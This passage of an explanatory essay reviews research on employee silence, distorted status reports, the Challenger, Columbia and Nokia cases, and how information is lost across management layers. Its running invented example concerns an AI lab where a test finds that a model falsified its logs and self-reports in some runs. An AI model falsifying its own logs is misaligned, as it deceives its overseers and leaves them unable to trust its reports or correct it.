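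A quarter of Milliken's interviewees said they stayed silent because speaking up would be futile, which seems at odds with Sherf and colleagues' finding that perceived impact has little to do with silence. Part of the reason may be that Milliken's interviewers asked about particular incidents, while Sherf and colleagues studied general habits. The form of silence may also matter. *When is silence golden*, another meta-analysis, also found that psychological safety mattered a great deal for silence, but its results varied with the form of silence. In the Portuguese survey, resigned silence was about as common as fearful silence, with team averages of 2.60 and 2.55 out of 7. A single figure for all silence could therefore understate how much futility matters among people who have given up.

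Some employees may believe both that others can hurt them for speaking up and that nobody will act on what they say. Someone without power has reason to expect both. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, in which people who felt they had little power were more likely to stay silent. The effect was weaker when employees thought their supervisor was open to input.

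### The state of the research

In a 2023 review of 158 papers, Morrison accepts that researchers cannot explain silence by simply reversing their explanations of speaking up. The review also reports a study of 33 countries that found more resigned silence, but not more fearful silence, where people more readily accept unequal power. So employees in very hierarchical cultures may expect less to come of speaking up without being more afraid than others.

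*Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) pooled 84 studies with 34,975 participants. People who withheld more and spoke up less tended to be more burned out, with an overall correlation of .36. The correlation doesn't show which comes first. Holding things back may wear people out, and worn-out people may lack the energy to raise a problem.

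This research is only partly about bad news. Of the ten statements that Knoll and colleagues used, only three mention problems or errors. The others concern ideas, suggestions, questions and improvements. The difference matters because, according to Morrison's review, people feel more anxious after pointing out a problem and prouder after making a suggestion. Morrison adds that the standard questionnaires on speaking up do not cover misconduct, harassment or fraud.

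The questionnaires also measure how often people speak up or stay silent, which gives little information about how accurate they are when they speak. If the researcher told her team lead that the model's self-reports "look a bit off", she would probably count as having spoken up, even if she thought the problem was serious.

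## How a report to a direct superior gets altered

If the researcher says only that some results "look a bit off", her team lead misses most of what she knows. Measuring the loss at this one step means comparing what the subordinate knew with what the superior was told, which is difficult in a working organization because the subordinate may be the only person who knows the full story. Researchers studying this have mostly asked people how accurately they report, or given them made-up information in a role-play and counted what they passed on. Software projects offer another way to measure the loss, because people eventually find out that a system is late or unfinished, however good its reports looked.

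### Ambition, insecurity and trust

In 1957, Simon proposed that a subordinate will pass information up if any one of three conditions holds. As Barndt recounts them, the conditions are that the news has no unpleasant consequences for the sender, that the boss would find out anyway, and that the boss needs it for dealing with people higher up and would be embarrassed without it. The researcher's finding about the falsified logs does not clearly meet any of them. It could cause her trouble, nobody else is likely to mention it, and the team lead would need it only if the department head asked.

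The early field studies looked at which subordinates sent inaccurate reports. Read linked ambition to inaccuracy in 1962, and Athanassiades found something similar in 1973 in a study of two occupational groups. People distorted their reports more if they strongly wanted to advance or felt insecure, and less if they had more freedom in how they did their work. Athanassiades thought subordinates distorted reports to pursue their own goals. That would explain why someone hoping for promotion and someone afraid of dismissal might both make the same report more favorable.

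Other researchers doubted that ambition mattered much. O'Reilly's 1978 study, which combined laboratory and field work, found less deliberate distortion among people with little ambition, but the evidence was statistically weak and O'Reilly considered the link unimportant. Burchette, Porter, Blalack and Davis had reached the same view a year earlier in a study of four organizations. However, *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) cites a 2013 study of software projects in which people with higher career aspirations were more likely to misreport a project's status. The results may differ because a status report also reflects on the project manager's own work, so an ambitious manager has more to gain by making the project look better.

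The results for trust are more consistent. Four studies between 1962 and 1978 found that subordinates who trusted their superior reported more openly or accurately, and Barndt describes the link as strong in all of them. Subordinates also reported more openly to superiors who seemed to have more influence, but O'Reilly and the Burchette group thought influence mattered much less than trust. Barndt therefore advises project managers, who can't do much about a subordinate's ambition, to build trust by listening patiently and sharing more information themselves.

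Whether superiors share information seems to matter because subordinates respond in kind. *Why Do Subordinates Lie To Their Superiors?* (Hubbell, 2000) describes a 1986 study by Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani in which subordinates told more to superiors who communicated often, and withheld and distorted more when their superiors withheld information. These are correlations, so the influence could also run the other way. A manager who keeps getting unreliable reports may stop confiding in the people who write them.

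Hubbell offers two theories of why trust matters. According to *social exchange theory*, people treat others as they are treated, so an honest boss gets honest reports. *Agency theory* assumes that people act in their own interest. The boss wants good performance, the subordinate wants a raise, and the boss can't judge the work without truthful information from the subordinate. If people simply return honesty, a boss can get more accurate reports by being more open. But if self-interest matters too, some reports will stay distorted until reporting bad news no longer hurts the sender. O'Reilly found that people held back unfavorable news even from a superior they trusted, which suggests that openness alone is not enough.

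### How much gets through in a role-play

The most direct estimates of how much information is lost in one handover come from role-plays in which 63 to 77 percent of the important information reached the supervisor. David Boyles and Harvey Wicker ran two of them for a 1977 master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology. Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts published the other work, on a personnel department, in 1974.

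In Barndt's first Air Force role-play, the subordinates passed along 63 percent of the important items but only about a third of the rest. The second share can be calculated from Barndt's other figures. The subordinates passed along 54 of every 100 items, and 83 percent of those, or about 45, were important. Since those 45 were 63 percent of all the important items, about 71 of every 100 items were important and 29 were not, and the subordinates passed along about 9 of the 29. In the second role-play they passed along 77 percent of the important items and, again, about a third of the rest.

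So the Air Force subordinates, unlike those in the personnel role-play, had a fair idea of what mattered but still left out much of it. They may not have been trying to conceal anything. Barndt points out that people forget things or get drawn onto another topic in an unplanned conversation, and that they cut a message short when the boss looks impatient or tired.

These percentages could be too high or too low for a real workplace. A real supervisor can ask questions over several days and may learn some of the missing facts that way. But a real subordinate, unlike a role-player, has a career to protect and so may have good reason to leave out the worst items.

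### A status report in green, amber and red

In the 1990s researchers began to study how people report on software projects, partly because of some expensive surprises. One was CONFIRM, a joint reservation system on which Marriott, Hilton, Budget Rent-a-Car and AMRIS lost $125 million. According to Keil and colleagues, senior managers said they had not known the true state of the project and blamed employees for not telling them in time. The managers had an interest in saying this, but if it was true, they could not have stopped or changed the project before most of the money was gone.

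Many organizations sum up a project's condition as green, amber or red. Suppose a team at the invented AI lab has six months to build software that detects falsified logs. The plan calls for 30 features. After four months 20 of them should work, but only 12 do. At that pace, three a month, the other 18 will take six more months instead of two, so the project will finish four months late. At this lab, green means on schedule, amber means up to two months late, and red means later than that. The project is clearly red, but the project manager could report it to the department head in any of these ways:

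| Alteration | Color | What the project manager writes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Red | "12 of 30 features work, and the plan was 20. At this pace we will finish four months late." |
| Softening | Amber | "We are a little behind and working to catch up." |
| Delay | Green | "Same status as last month. We are preparing a new schedule estimate." |
| Selection | Green | "We finished four features this month, our best result so far." |
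| Omission | Green | "Spending is on budget." |
| Redefinition | Green | "Phase 1 is complete. The remaining 18 features will follow in phase 2." |

In the rows for selection and omission, every word of the text may be true, and only the color is wrong. Redefinition changes the plan instead of the report, so if phase 1 now consists of the 12 features that work, even the color is correct under the new plan. A department head who checked each statement would find no error, and would have to compare the report with the original plan to notice that 18 features had moved out of phase 1.

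A report can also make a project look worse than it is. A project manager who wants two more engineers might report an amber project as red, or promise a later date than they expect to need so that they can beat it. This could lead the department head to take staff away from a project that needs them more.

### What project managers actually did

Keil and colleagues found several of these alterations in nine IT projects run by agencies of one American state. An oversight board rated each project green, yellow or red every month, and could cut off its funding by withdrawing approval. When the research began, the board rated eight of the nine green. The researchers interviewed 95 people over ten months, including project managers, users, contractors and the board's own staff, and found misreporting on eight of the nine projects.

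Managers often redefined what counted as complete. On one project, they reported unfinished work as complete and moved about $150,000 of it into later phases that were each small enough to avoid the board's review. Managers of another project kept delivering numbered releases on schedule, but with much less in them than promised. Interviewees thought the board checked only that something arrived on each date.

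Others gave the board accurate information in a form that was easy to miss. One supervisor knew that a training program could not finish by the deadline but did not list this as a risk, though anyone who added up the times in the monthly reports would have seen the problem. This gives the sender some protection if the project fails, because they can truthfully say that the board had the information all along.

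Some managers altered the figures in their reports. An interviewee described projects with "two sets of books", one with actual costs and dates for internal use and one with padded figures for the auditors. On another project, the reports listed contractors at the budgeted $60 an hour although the agency was paying more. The managers of a third project reported the delay but not its cause, and the agency ended up paying half of the vendor's budget for a tenth of the promised functions.

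Most of these reports went to an outside board, so they are limited evidence about reports to a boss. Many interviewees thought the board treated them unfairly and that reporting to it was a waste of time. An employee might be more honest with a manager who can help, or less honest with one who controls promotions. One project had the same problem inside the agency, where team leaders told executives only what they considered relevant to their own teams. An observer there said one had to "talk to people in the hall" to learn what was going on.

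Closer checking sometimes made the reports worse. When the board's staff noticed evasive reports, they suspected deception or incompetence and asked more questions. Project managers took the questions as persecution and volunteered even less. On the most troubled project, someone asked a project manager whether there was a schedule for which counties would get the system next. The team knew which counties were next but had not set dates, so the manager answered only "no". Soon the head of the agency was hearing that the team had no schedule, and distrust had made the project look worse than it was. The one project without misreporting avoided this cycle after its staff met with the auditors and agreed on what the reports should contain.

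Programmers call it "green shifting" when reports grow more optimistic on the way up. Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for software developers, traces the term to a conversation at a conference in Belgium in 2005 and recommends that senior managers attend the team's regular progress meetings instead of relying on written reports.

### How often status reports are biased

A status report can be wrong even if nobody slants it, because it takes experience to judge how far along a piece of software is. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2002) therefore separates *error*, a project manager's mistake about the project's condition, from *bias*, the tendency to report it as better than the manager believes. In its probabilistic model, the two together can produce very large gaps between a project's true and reported status, and the size of the gap depends heavily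 on the amount of bias.

Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) studied bias in both directions in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*. According to Keil and colleagues, this line of work suggests that 60 percent of status reports on high-risk projects are biased, and that the bias is twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. Out of 100 such reports, 40 would be too optimistic, 20 would be too pessimistic, and 40 would match what the project manager believes.

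A hypothetical example shows how error and bias combine. Suppose that managers recognize a red project as red 70 percent of the time and otherwise take it for amber. Suppose also that they report 40 percent of projects as one color better than they believe them to be, and 20 percent as one color worse, where a worse color exists. Of 100 projects that are truly red, managers will see 70 as red and report 42 of these as red and 28 as amber. Of the 30 they mistake for amber, they will report 12 as green, 12 as amber and 6 as red. The superior therefore sees 48 red projects, 40 amber ones and 12 green ones. More than half of the failing projects look better than they are, and 6 of the 48 reported as red have the right color only because managers misjudged them and then reported them as worse than they believed.

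The 60 percent figure is much less reliable than it looks. It came from a simulation based on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers, not from comparing a large set of reports with the projects they described. It is also an estimate for high-risk projects, where managers have the most to hide. It is still a reasonable starting point for a calculation like the one above.

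Better evidence links poor reporting to poor results. *The Linkage Between Reporting Quality and Performance in Information Systems Projects* (Iacovou, Smith and Thompson, 2005) describes separate surveys of people who sent status reports and people who received them. In both, better reporting went with better results on the task and better psychological outcomes. Among recipients, it also went with better outcomes for the organization. Accurate reports may help managers rescue a project, but a failing project also gives people more reason to misreport, and the surveys can't separate these two explanations.

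The same three researchers later surveyed 561 project managers about their reports to the executives responsible for their projects, and published the results in 2009. Optimistic bias lowered the quality of reporting, and better reporting was again associated with better project performance. The executive's power, the quality of the executive's communication and the manager's trust in the executive all directly affected how selectively managers reported. The effect of trust fits the studies from the 1960s and 1970s, although both the survey and those studies rely largely on self-reports.

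Keil and colleagues also describe a 2009 study of the wider workplace, which found that project members misreported less if they thought people in their organization followed rules strictly, and more if they thought people there mainly looked after themselves. This is some evidence that formality doesn't always make reports less honest. A clear rule about when a project must be reported as red gives a manager less room to call it amber.

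### What role-plays and questionnaires can show

Much of the research on software projects uses invented situations. In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) ran an experiment on people's reluctance to report bad news about a project, either inside the organization or to someone outside it. Among other things, they varied how much harm the project's failure would do. Keil and colleagues list other influences found in such experiments, including whether the person is at fault, how urgent the matter is and whether there is someone else to blame.

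In *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects* (2009), Park and Keil used a role-play to test Morrison and Milliken's idea that organizations can develop a climate of silence. They examined organizational structures and policies, managers' practices, and demographic differences between employees and top managers. All three contributed to a climate of silence and made people less willing to report, both through that climate and directly. This suggests that changing the climate alone would not remove their influence.

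Role-plays are good for comparing situations, because everyone gets the same facts except for the one detail the researchers change. They are much worse for measuring how often people conceal things, because participants risk nothing by promising honesty to an imaginary boss. Most role-plays also measure only whether a person would report the bad news or withhold it, as Keil and colleagues point out, whereas the project manager who writes "a little behind" does some of each. Hubbell came closer to real reports by giving employees of two credit unions, a car-parts supplier and a public relations firm a hypothetical situation and asking how likely they were to use various messages, some truthful and some deceptive.

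Strauss designed a questionnaire, the *Upward Communication Distortion Index*, to measure how inclined people are to distort negative news for their superiors, and tested it on senior civilian employees of the US Army in *The Distortion of Upward Communication in Military Organizations* (2011). The employees also answered questions about their relationship with their superior, how much control they felt they had over events, how much they liked to think things through and how well they tolerated ambiguity. Strauss found no conclusive link between any of these and the index, only weak correlations with two of its subscales.

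The result for relationships is surprising because earlier studies had strongly linked trust to honest reports. Perhaps the Army employees were too similar to one another for a link to show, or perhaps the index does not measure what people do. A 2025 master's thesis used the index outside the military, with 351 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to examine whether scores vary with an organization's culture, such as whether it is more like a family or a formal hierarchy. But, as in the Portuguese survey of unspoken beliefs, the same people supplied both sets of answers. Neither thesis compared people's answers with reports they had sent.

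People who distort reports may not admit it even in a confidential interview. Senior managers on the state's most troubled project were reluctant to tell Keil and colleagues that they had hidden anything, though some agreed that they were "self-censoring". The recipients of the reports can describe only the distortions they noticed. A company could avoid both problems by keeping its old status reports and checking how many late projects had been reported as green a month or two before the deadline.

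Keil and colleagues interviewed both sides, so they could see what recipients miss. On one project, managers told the board they needed $500,000 for a database they had overlooked. An executive at the agency told the interviewers that some of the money had gone to hardware, training and system improvements, and that the managers had kept this from the board because it would ask whether the project was growing. One of the board's quality reviewers said of the same project, "they didn't try to hide anything from us".

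## What middle managers do with bad news they receive

Suppose the researcher tells her team lead plainly that the model falsified its log in 12 of 200 runs. Whether the department head finds out now depends on the team lead, who did not see the runs and has less time to think about them. She may be as reluctant to tell the department head as the researcher was to tell her. Unlike the researcher, a manager can also often deal with a problem without telling anyone above her.

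### Between hearing and telling

The team lead has to notice the news before she can act on it. If it is on page nine of a test report, and she is reading only to find out whether the tests are finished, she may miss it. She also has to believe it. New tests often raise false alarms, and she may reasonably doubt this one. Then she has to judge how much it matters. Twelve runs out of 200 may seem few to her, especially if nobody reminds her that the previous model did this only once.

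Next she decides whether her own team can handle it. She might ask a colleague to adjust the model's training, and if the next test finds only two falsified logs, she may regard the problem as solved. Managers are supposed to solve problems, but the department head would never learn that anything had happened. Another team's model might have the same fault. Even if the team lead thinks the department head should know, she has to find time to say so, and their half-hour meeting this week may already be full.

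A middle manager who receives bad news has to notice it, believe it, judge how serious it is and pass it on, and she can fail at any of these steps without telling a lie. If she does each step correctly nine times out of ten, only about 66 percent of serious news will reach the department head (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The department head can't tell a missed paragraph from a deliberate cover-up, because no news arrives in either case, but the two need different remedies. A clearer report would help a manager who overlooks the news, but not one who reads it and doesn't believe it.

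### Why managers doubt criticism from below

*Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of Morrison and Milliken's 2000 article on organizational silence, traces much of that silence to the managers who would have to listen. People who feel threatened by criticism often ignore it, call it inaccurate or attack the person who brought it, and managers may feel a particular need to avoid looking incompetent. People also see criticism from a subordinate as less accurate and less legitimate than criticism from a boss. Managers therefore tend to discount warnings from below for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

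Morrison and Milliken suggest that when employees object to a planned change, managers may also explain the objection away by assuming that the employees feel personally threatened or have not understood the plan. Their argument is mostly theoretical, but they cite an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged employees to express opinions openly. These supervisors are often the first managers to hear bad news, and most of them apparently did not feel encouraged to be frank themselves.

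In *Critical upward feedback in organisations*, Tourish and Robson (2003) watched a group of senior managers receive bad news. They surveyed 146 of the 3,500 employees of a European health-care organization, interviewed 15, and held six focus groups with 23 people in all. On average, employees rated the amount of information they sent on important issues at 2.8 and the amount they needed to send at 4.0. First-line managers felt the greatest need to send more, with an average of 4.2.

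The chief executive and seven directors who ran the organization were convinced that people felt free to speak candidly to them. They blamed the general managers just below them for failing to pass information up or down. Employees elsewhere in the organization thought the general managers had an impossible job, since each had to coordinate seven groups of services in one area while dealing with all seven directors. A general manager who passed on little may have had too much information coming in, but the directors never raised this possibility.

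When Tourish and Robson presented their results, the directors objected that the sample was too small. They consulted a statistician, who told them it was large enough, but they disregarded this. Yet they accepted the favorable results, such as employees' high trust in their immediate managers, without discussion. When they heard that many employees had called them "control freaks", one director took it as a compliment to their high standards. A new member of the group had privately used much the same phrase about her colleagues, but in the meeting she agreed with them. The group decided to suppress the report.

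Tourish and Robson wrote the report, so they were not neutral judges of how the directors received it, and their account covers only one group of executives. But the directors' double standard is hard to dismiss, because a sample too small to support the report's criticism could not support its praise either. A team lead who reruns only the tests with worrying results makes the same mistake.

Managers may also believe they already hear plenty of criticism. Tourish and Robson cite a 1996 study in which managers recalled many more instances of negative feedback from subordinates than the subordinates did, although the two groups agreed about the amount of positive feedback. If criticism is more memorable than praise, a manager who hears very little criticism may still think they hear a lot.

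Besides defensiveness, a lack of authority or incentive to act may explain why managers receive bad news poorly. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* recommends looking at how much authority managers have and what their employers reward. Changing a practice takes time and causes disruption, so managers rewarded for immediate results may avoid asking for ideas even if they mean well. The invented team lead cannot postpone the release, so the warning gives her a responsibility she has no power to meet.

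### Whether the news reaches someone who can act

News that reaches the wrong person may do no good even if that person believes it. In the first study in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013), 117 professionals and managers described times they had spoken up to a boss, a coworker or a manager elsewhere in the organization. In half of the cases involving a boss, they mentioned the boss's power to commit resources or make the decision. In a quarter, they were counting on the boss to influence someone else, often someone higher up. One respondent said that getting the boss to take suggestions to the executives was "the only way to get anything done".

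Respondents thought a coworker could resolve the issue in only 21 percent of cases, and they often talked to coworkers to check whether the concern made sense or to let off steam. These conversations can improve a message before it goes up. Where the order of conversations was clear, people had talked to someone else first in 46 percent of cases involving a boss and 70 percent of those involving a manager outside their chain of command. The risk is that people raise the problem only with coworkers who can do nothing about it.

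Detert and colleagues then surveyed 801 employees and their managers in 93 branches of nine credit unions, and asked senior executives to rate each branch about a year later. A branch's rating was 0.20 points higher for each additional employee of the branch who brought ideas to its manager, and 0.12 points higher for each employee of another branch who did so. These differences are modest but useful, given that the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.97. Branches did worse when employees mostly shared ideas among themselves. A branch in which half of all possible pairs of coworkers exchanged ideas scored about 0.39 points lower than one in which a quarter did.

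Branch performance was linked to how many people spoke to the manager, but not to how often they spoke. This may be because a manager learns more from eight people who each see a different part of the work than from one who comes by every day. The study does not prove that speaking up made the branches better, because good managers may both attract ideas and run good branches, although Detert and colleagues adjusted for earlier ratings of the managers. When they also adjusted for friendships and for who went to whom for advice, the link between branch performance and ideas from a manager's own staff weakened enough that it could plausibly be due to chance.

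Managers also differ in their ability to act on what they hear. *The Agency to Implement Voice* (Burris, McClean and colleagues, 2022) followed 227 salespeople at an American insurance company for three months. Those who spoke up more to their managers later performed better on the company's measures, such as sales and customer satisfaction. The link was clear only where other managers rated the salesperson's manager as competent. Under managers rated less competent, it was about a quarter as strong and could have been due to chance.

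The second study by Burris and colleagues comes closer to what a manager does after hearing something. Employees in various industries described an idea they had just raised with their boss, and about two weeks later the boss reported what had happened to it. Among the 87 pairs, employees saw more progress on their ideas when the boss had committed more resources. The researchers asked about money and time, but also about whether the boss had navigated office politics or used personal influence to promote the idea, so their measure of resources partly reflects willingness to take a matter to other people.

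The study sensibly left out bosses who could not remember the conversation, since they couldn't have described their response, but this removed the cases where the idea failed at the first step. Only 11 percent of the people invited ended up in a matched pair, so the sample may also favor employees and bosses who get along.

Both papers are about suggestions for improvement, which limits how far they apply to bad news. A branch manager can try a suggested way of greeting customers the same afternoon, but a warning more often requires stopping or postponing a plan, and the person with the authority to do that may be several layers up. The manager who first hears the warning then has to persuade others, and the evidence on how well managers do this comes mainly from disasters.

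### What investigators can learn from disasters

Investigators usually examine an organization closely only after something has gone badly wrong, which limits what their findings can prove. Suppose managers neglect a warning in 80 of every 100 projects, and 5 of the 100 fail for unrelated reasons. Investigators who examine the 5 failures will find a neglected warning in about 4 of them and will be tempted to blame it. To find out whether neglected warnings cause failures, they would also need to examine the 95 projects that went well. But investigators can use documents and testimony to follow a particular warning from one person to the next, which no survey can do.

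### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters that rubber seals called O-rings should have kept closed. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. By the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

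Engineers disagreed with each other as well as with managers. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the shuttle's main engines, estimated the chance of engine failure at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall center estimated it at 1 in 300. The managers the Marshall engineers reported to said 1 in 100,000, so the estimate fell by a factor of more than 300 across a single reporting line. Feynman could not tell whether managers exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect its funding or believed their own figure, which would imply "an almost incredible lack of communication". He interviewed engineers after the accident, which may have made them more pessimistic.

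Managers also took earlier successes as proof of safety. The shuttle had already flown 24 times without losing a crew. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was still 79 percent, and if it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was nearly 100 percent, so the record was little help in judging which estimate was right. The record also included warnings of danger, as hot gas had eroded O-rings on several flights. On one flight, the gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through its radius. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because tests had shown that a ring failed only when cut through a full radius. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, and that nobody understood why the damage was sometimes worse.

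These officials had noticed the erosion and believed the reports of it, but misjudged what it meant. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters had gradually come to see the erosion as normal. Each time they found damage, they worked out a technical reason why it was acceptable, and each safe return made the next, slightly worse result easier to accept. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*, in which people get so used to a departure from the original standard that they stop seeing it as one. Her account challenged the view, held by many people, that managers knew of a serious danger and hid it or gambled on it.

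In Vaughan's account, the boosters' engineers had repeatedly supported flying on earlier flights. When senior officials heard that the risk was acceptable, the people below them believed it was, so more honest reporting would not have helped much on those flights.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching in unusually cold weather. Managers at Marshall challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers and recommended the launch. The Marshall managers did not tell the officials with final authority about the dispute. The presidential commission saw this as a serious failure of communication. Vaughan emphasized that the Marshall managers believed they had followed the rules, because they had settled the question at their own level. A manager can therefore withhold a warning when they no longer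 think of it as one.

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. Feynman also described standards that slipped gradually, "often with apparently logical arguments", as engineers struggled to keep up with the flight schedule. He looked for the same slippage in parts of the shuttle that had not failed, which makes his evidence stronger than most disaster investigations provide. The main engines had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, but NASA had loosened its rules for them too. Aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, whereas NASA came to count only a complete break, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

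Feynman found no such decline in standards in the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested it as a suspicious customer would, and everyone took any error found at that stage very seriously. So standards did not slip everywhere in the agency, and lower standards did not always lead to disaster.

### Columbia

Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after managers had heard about the damage that destroyed it. About 82 seconds after launch on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Analysts saw the impact on film the next day, while the crew was still in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, published that August, traces how the engineers' worries about the wing moved up the organization over the following week.

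The engineers assessing the damage wanted the military to photograph the shuttle's wing in orbit. The board counted three separate requests, none of which succeeded. One went through engineering managers rather than the managers running the mission. The chair of the mission management team asked around to find out who needed the pictures, did not reach the engineers who did, and ended the effort. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA would normally have required proof that it was safe. They had little chance of proving it was unsafe without pictures.

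The engineers had to rely on a computer model that NASA had developed from tests with much smaller debris. One of their slides had a reassuring title about the test data, but a line near the bottom gave the foam's volume as about 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. On January 24, the engineers presented their analysis to a manager, who summarized it for the mission management team the same morning. The manager told the team that the foam might have damaged some heat-resistant tiles but did not threaten the flight, and did not convey how uncertain the engineers were. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

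The summary reported the engineers' conclusion fairly, but it left out the size of the foam and the missing pictures, which were the main reasons to distrust that conclusion. A manager who passes on only the conclusion can make a guess sound like a finding. The managers were also ready to accept the conclusion, because foam had hit the shuttle on many earlier flights and they had come to regard foam strikes mainly as a repair job between missions. The board drew on Vaughan's work and saw the same pattern here as in the O-ring erosion.

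### Nokia

In 2007 Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones, and by 2010 its share had fallen to about a third. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) explains the decline using 76 interviews, mostly with top managers, middle managers and engineers. Vuori and Huy found that top managers feared competitors and shareholders, so they pressed for faster results without fully explaining how serious the threat was. Middle managers mainly feared their superiors and one another. Some expected senior people to shout at them, and one director feared being fired for not promising enough.

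So middle managers' reports to their superiors were too positive. Interviewees described a demonstration that faked progress, unfavorable usability test results that were never reported upward, and meetings where people waited for someone else to mention a problem first. Top managers were poorly equipped to detect this because none of them was a software engineer. They also favored newcomers who promised more, which gave the others a reason to exaggerate.

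Vuori and Huy call Nokia an extreme case, and they interviewed people at least two years after the decline, when they may have found it more comfortable to blame fear of their bosses than poor judgment. To limit this problem, Vuori and Huy asked people at several levels about the same specific events and checked some accounts against internal documents. They also sent a summary of their findings to 331 former managers. Only 37 replied, and 34 of them agreed with the main points. Their later paper, *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions during Strategy Making* (2022), examines how Nokia managed a radical change of strategy. Other groups helped top managers revise their emotional reactions, which allowed them to reassess the company's situation using data.

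Even during Nokia's decline, one piece of bad news reached the top easily. About a year before Apple released the iPhone, a middle manager pointed out in a market review that Nokia had no touch screens and was not developing any. This went straight to the chief executive, who agreed, forwarded it to his subordinates with a request for action, and kept raising the subject in meetings. The middle manager was describing a competitor's strength and a gap in Nokia's plans, and did not have to admit that their own project was in trouble. Once Nokia was building a touch-screen phone, bad news about it meant that someone inside the company was behind schedule. One executive vice president thought the phone was almost ready when it was badly delayed.

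## How losses add up across several layers

Several managers stood between Nokia's engineers and its top executives, and each could make the news about a delayed phone sound a little better. Economists had warned since the 1960s that small distortions like these add up in a hierarchy with many layers.

Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, assumed that officials act in their own interest at least part of the time and concluded that they "inevitably distort information" on its way to their superiors. Some officials are "climbers", who want power, income and prestige, and others are "conservers", who want security and convenience. Neither type gains much by reporting trouble. Downs argued that under many common conditions these distortions accumulate as the number of levels rises. The people at the top may then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed.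 The paper gives no evidence for this because it is a short conference summary of a book, later published as *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), and leaves out all the explanations.

Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, made the related claim in 1965 that error increases exponentially with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message. He called this "whispering down the lane", after the children's game also known as telephone. Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson quote his claim in an essay for Econlib.

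Tullock described random errors, which can distort a message in any direction, while Downs expected errors that favor good news. The difference matters because random errors partly cancel. If four managers in a row each overstate or understate a delay by a week at random, the error in the final figure has a standard deviation of two weeks. If all four understate it by a week, the final figure is four weeks too low.

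Retelling alone does not make news more cheerful. The American Marketing Association's *Playing the Broken Phone Game* (2022) summarizes experiments by Shiri Melumad, Robert Meyer and Yoon Duk Kim in which consumers retold news stories one after another. The stories lost factual details, as Tullock would have expected, but they became more opinionated and more negative. These consumers were not reporting to a boss. If reports at work become more optimistic as they are passed up, the likely cause is what people want from their superiors, and a long chain only gives that motive more chances to affect the report.

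### The share that arrives

Suppose a share *r* of the important information survives each handover. After *k* handovers, the share that arrives is *rᵏ*. The table gives this share for three values of *r*.

| Handovers | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 2 | 81% | 64% | 49% |
| 3 | 73% | 51% | 34% |
| 4 | 66% | 41% | 24% |
| 5 | 59% | 33% | 17% |

The invented AI lab has five handovers, so at *r* = 0.8 about a third of what matters would reach the chief executive. The surviving share shrinks exponentially, so the total loss rises quickly and then levels off. At *r* = 0.8, the second handover removes 16 percent of the original information and the fifth removes 8 percent.

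These percentages depend on an assumed value of *r*, so they are not measurements. In the role-plays described earlier, 63 to 77 percent of the important items survived one handover, which at the same rate would leave 10 to 27 percent after five. But those subjects were sorting through raw facts. A research director who receives three sentences can forward all three, so later handovers may lose less than the first. They could also lose more, since the director knows less about the test and is less likely to notice when the important sentence is missing.

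The formula also assumes that every item has the same chance of surviving. Suppose instead that good news survives each handover 90 percent of the time and bad news 70 percent of the time, and that the front line sends equal amounts of both. After one handover, 56 percent of the surviving news is good, and after five, 78 percent is. Even if no one lies, a bias that a department head might barely notice produces a ratio of three and a half good items to one bad by the time the news reaches the chief executive. This example illustrates Downs's claim numerically.

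Tullock's point about complexity works the same way. The honest summary of the researcher's test had three essential parts: the new count, the old count and the unknown cause. If each part has a 95 percent chance of surviving each handover, independently of the others, all three have a 74 percent chance of reaching the department head after two handovers and a 46 percent chance of reaching the chief executive after five.

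### Depth grows more slowly than headcount

A company of *N* people where each manager has *s* direct reports has about log *N* / log *s* handovers from the front line to the top. With seven direct reports per manager, that gives about two handovers for 50 people and about four for 3,000, so the number of handovers only doubles when headcount grows sixtyfold. If *r* stays at 0.8, the share that reaches the top falls from 64 to 41 percent, and each doubling of headcount reduces it by about 8 percent of its previous value.

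That loss is real, but smaller than the sixtyfold growth might suggest. A change in *r* can matter as much. If *r* fell to 0.7 during the same growth, perhaps because the new managers were busy and did not know one another, only 24 percent would arrive.

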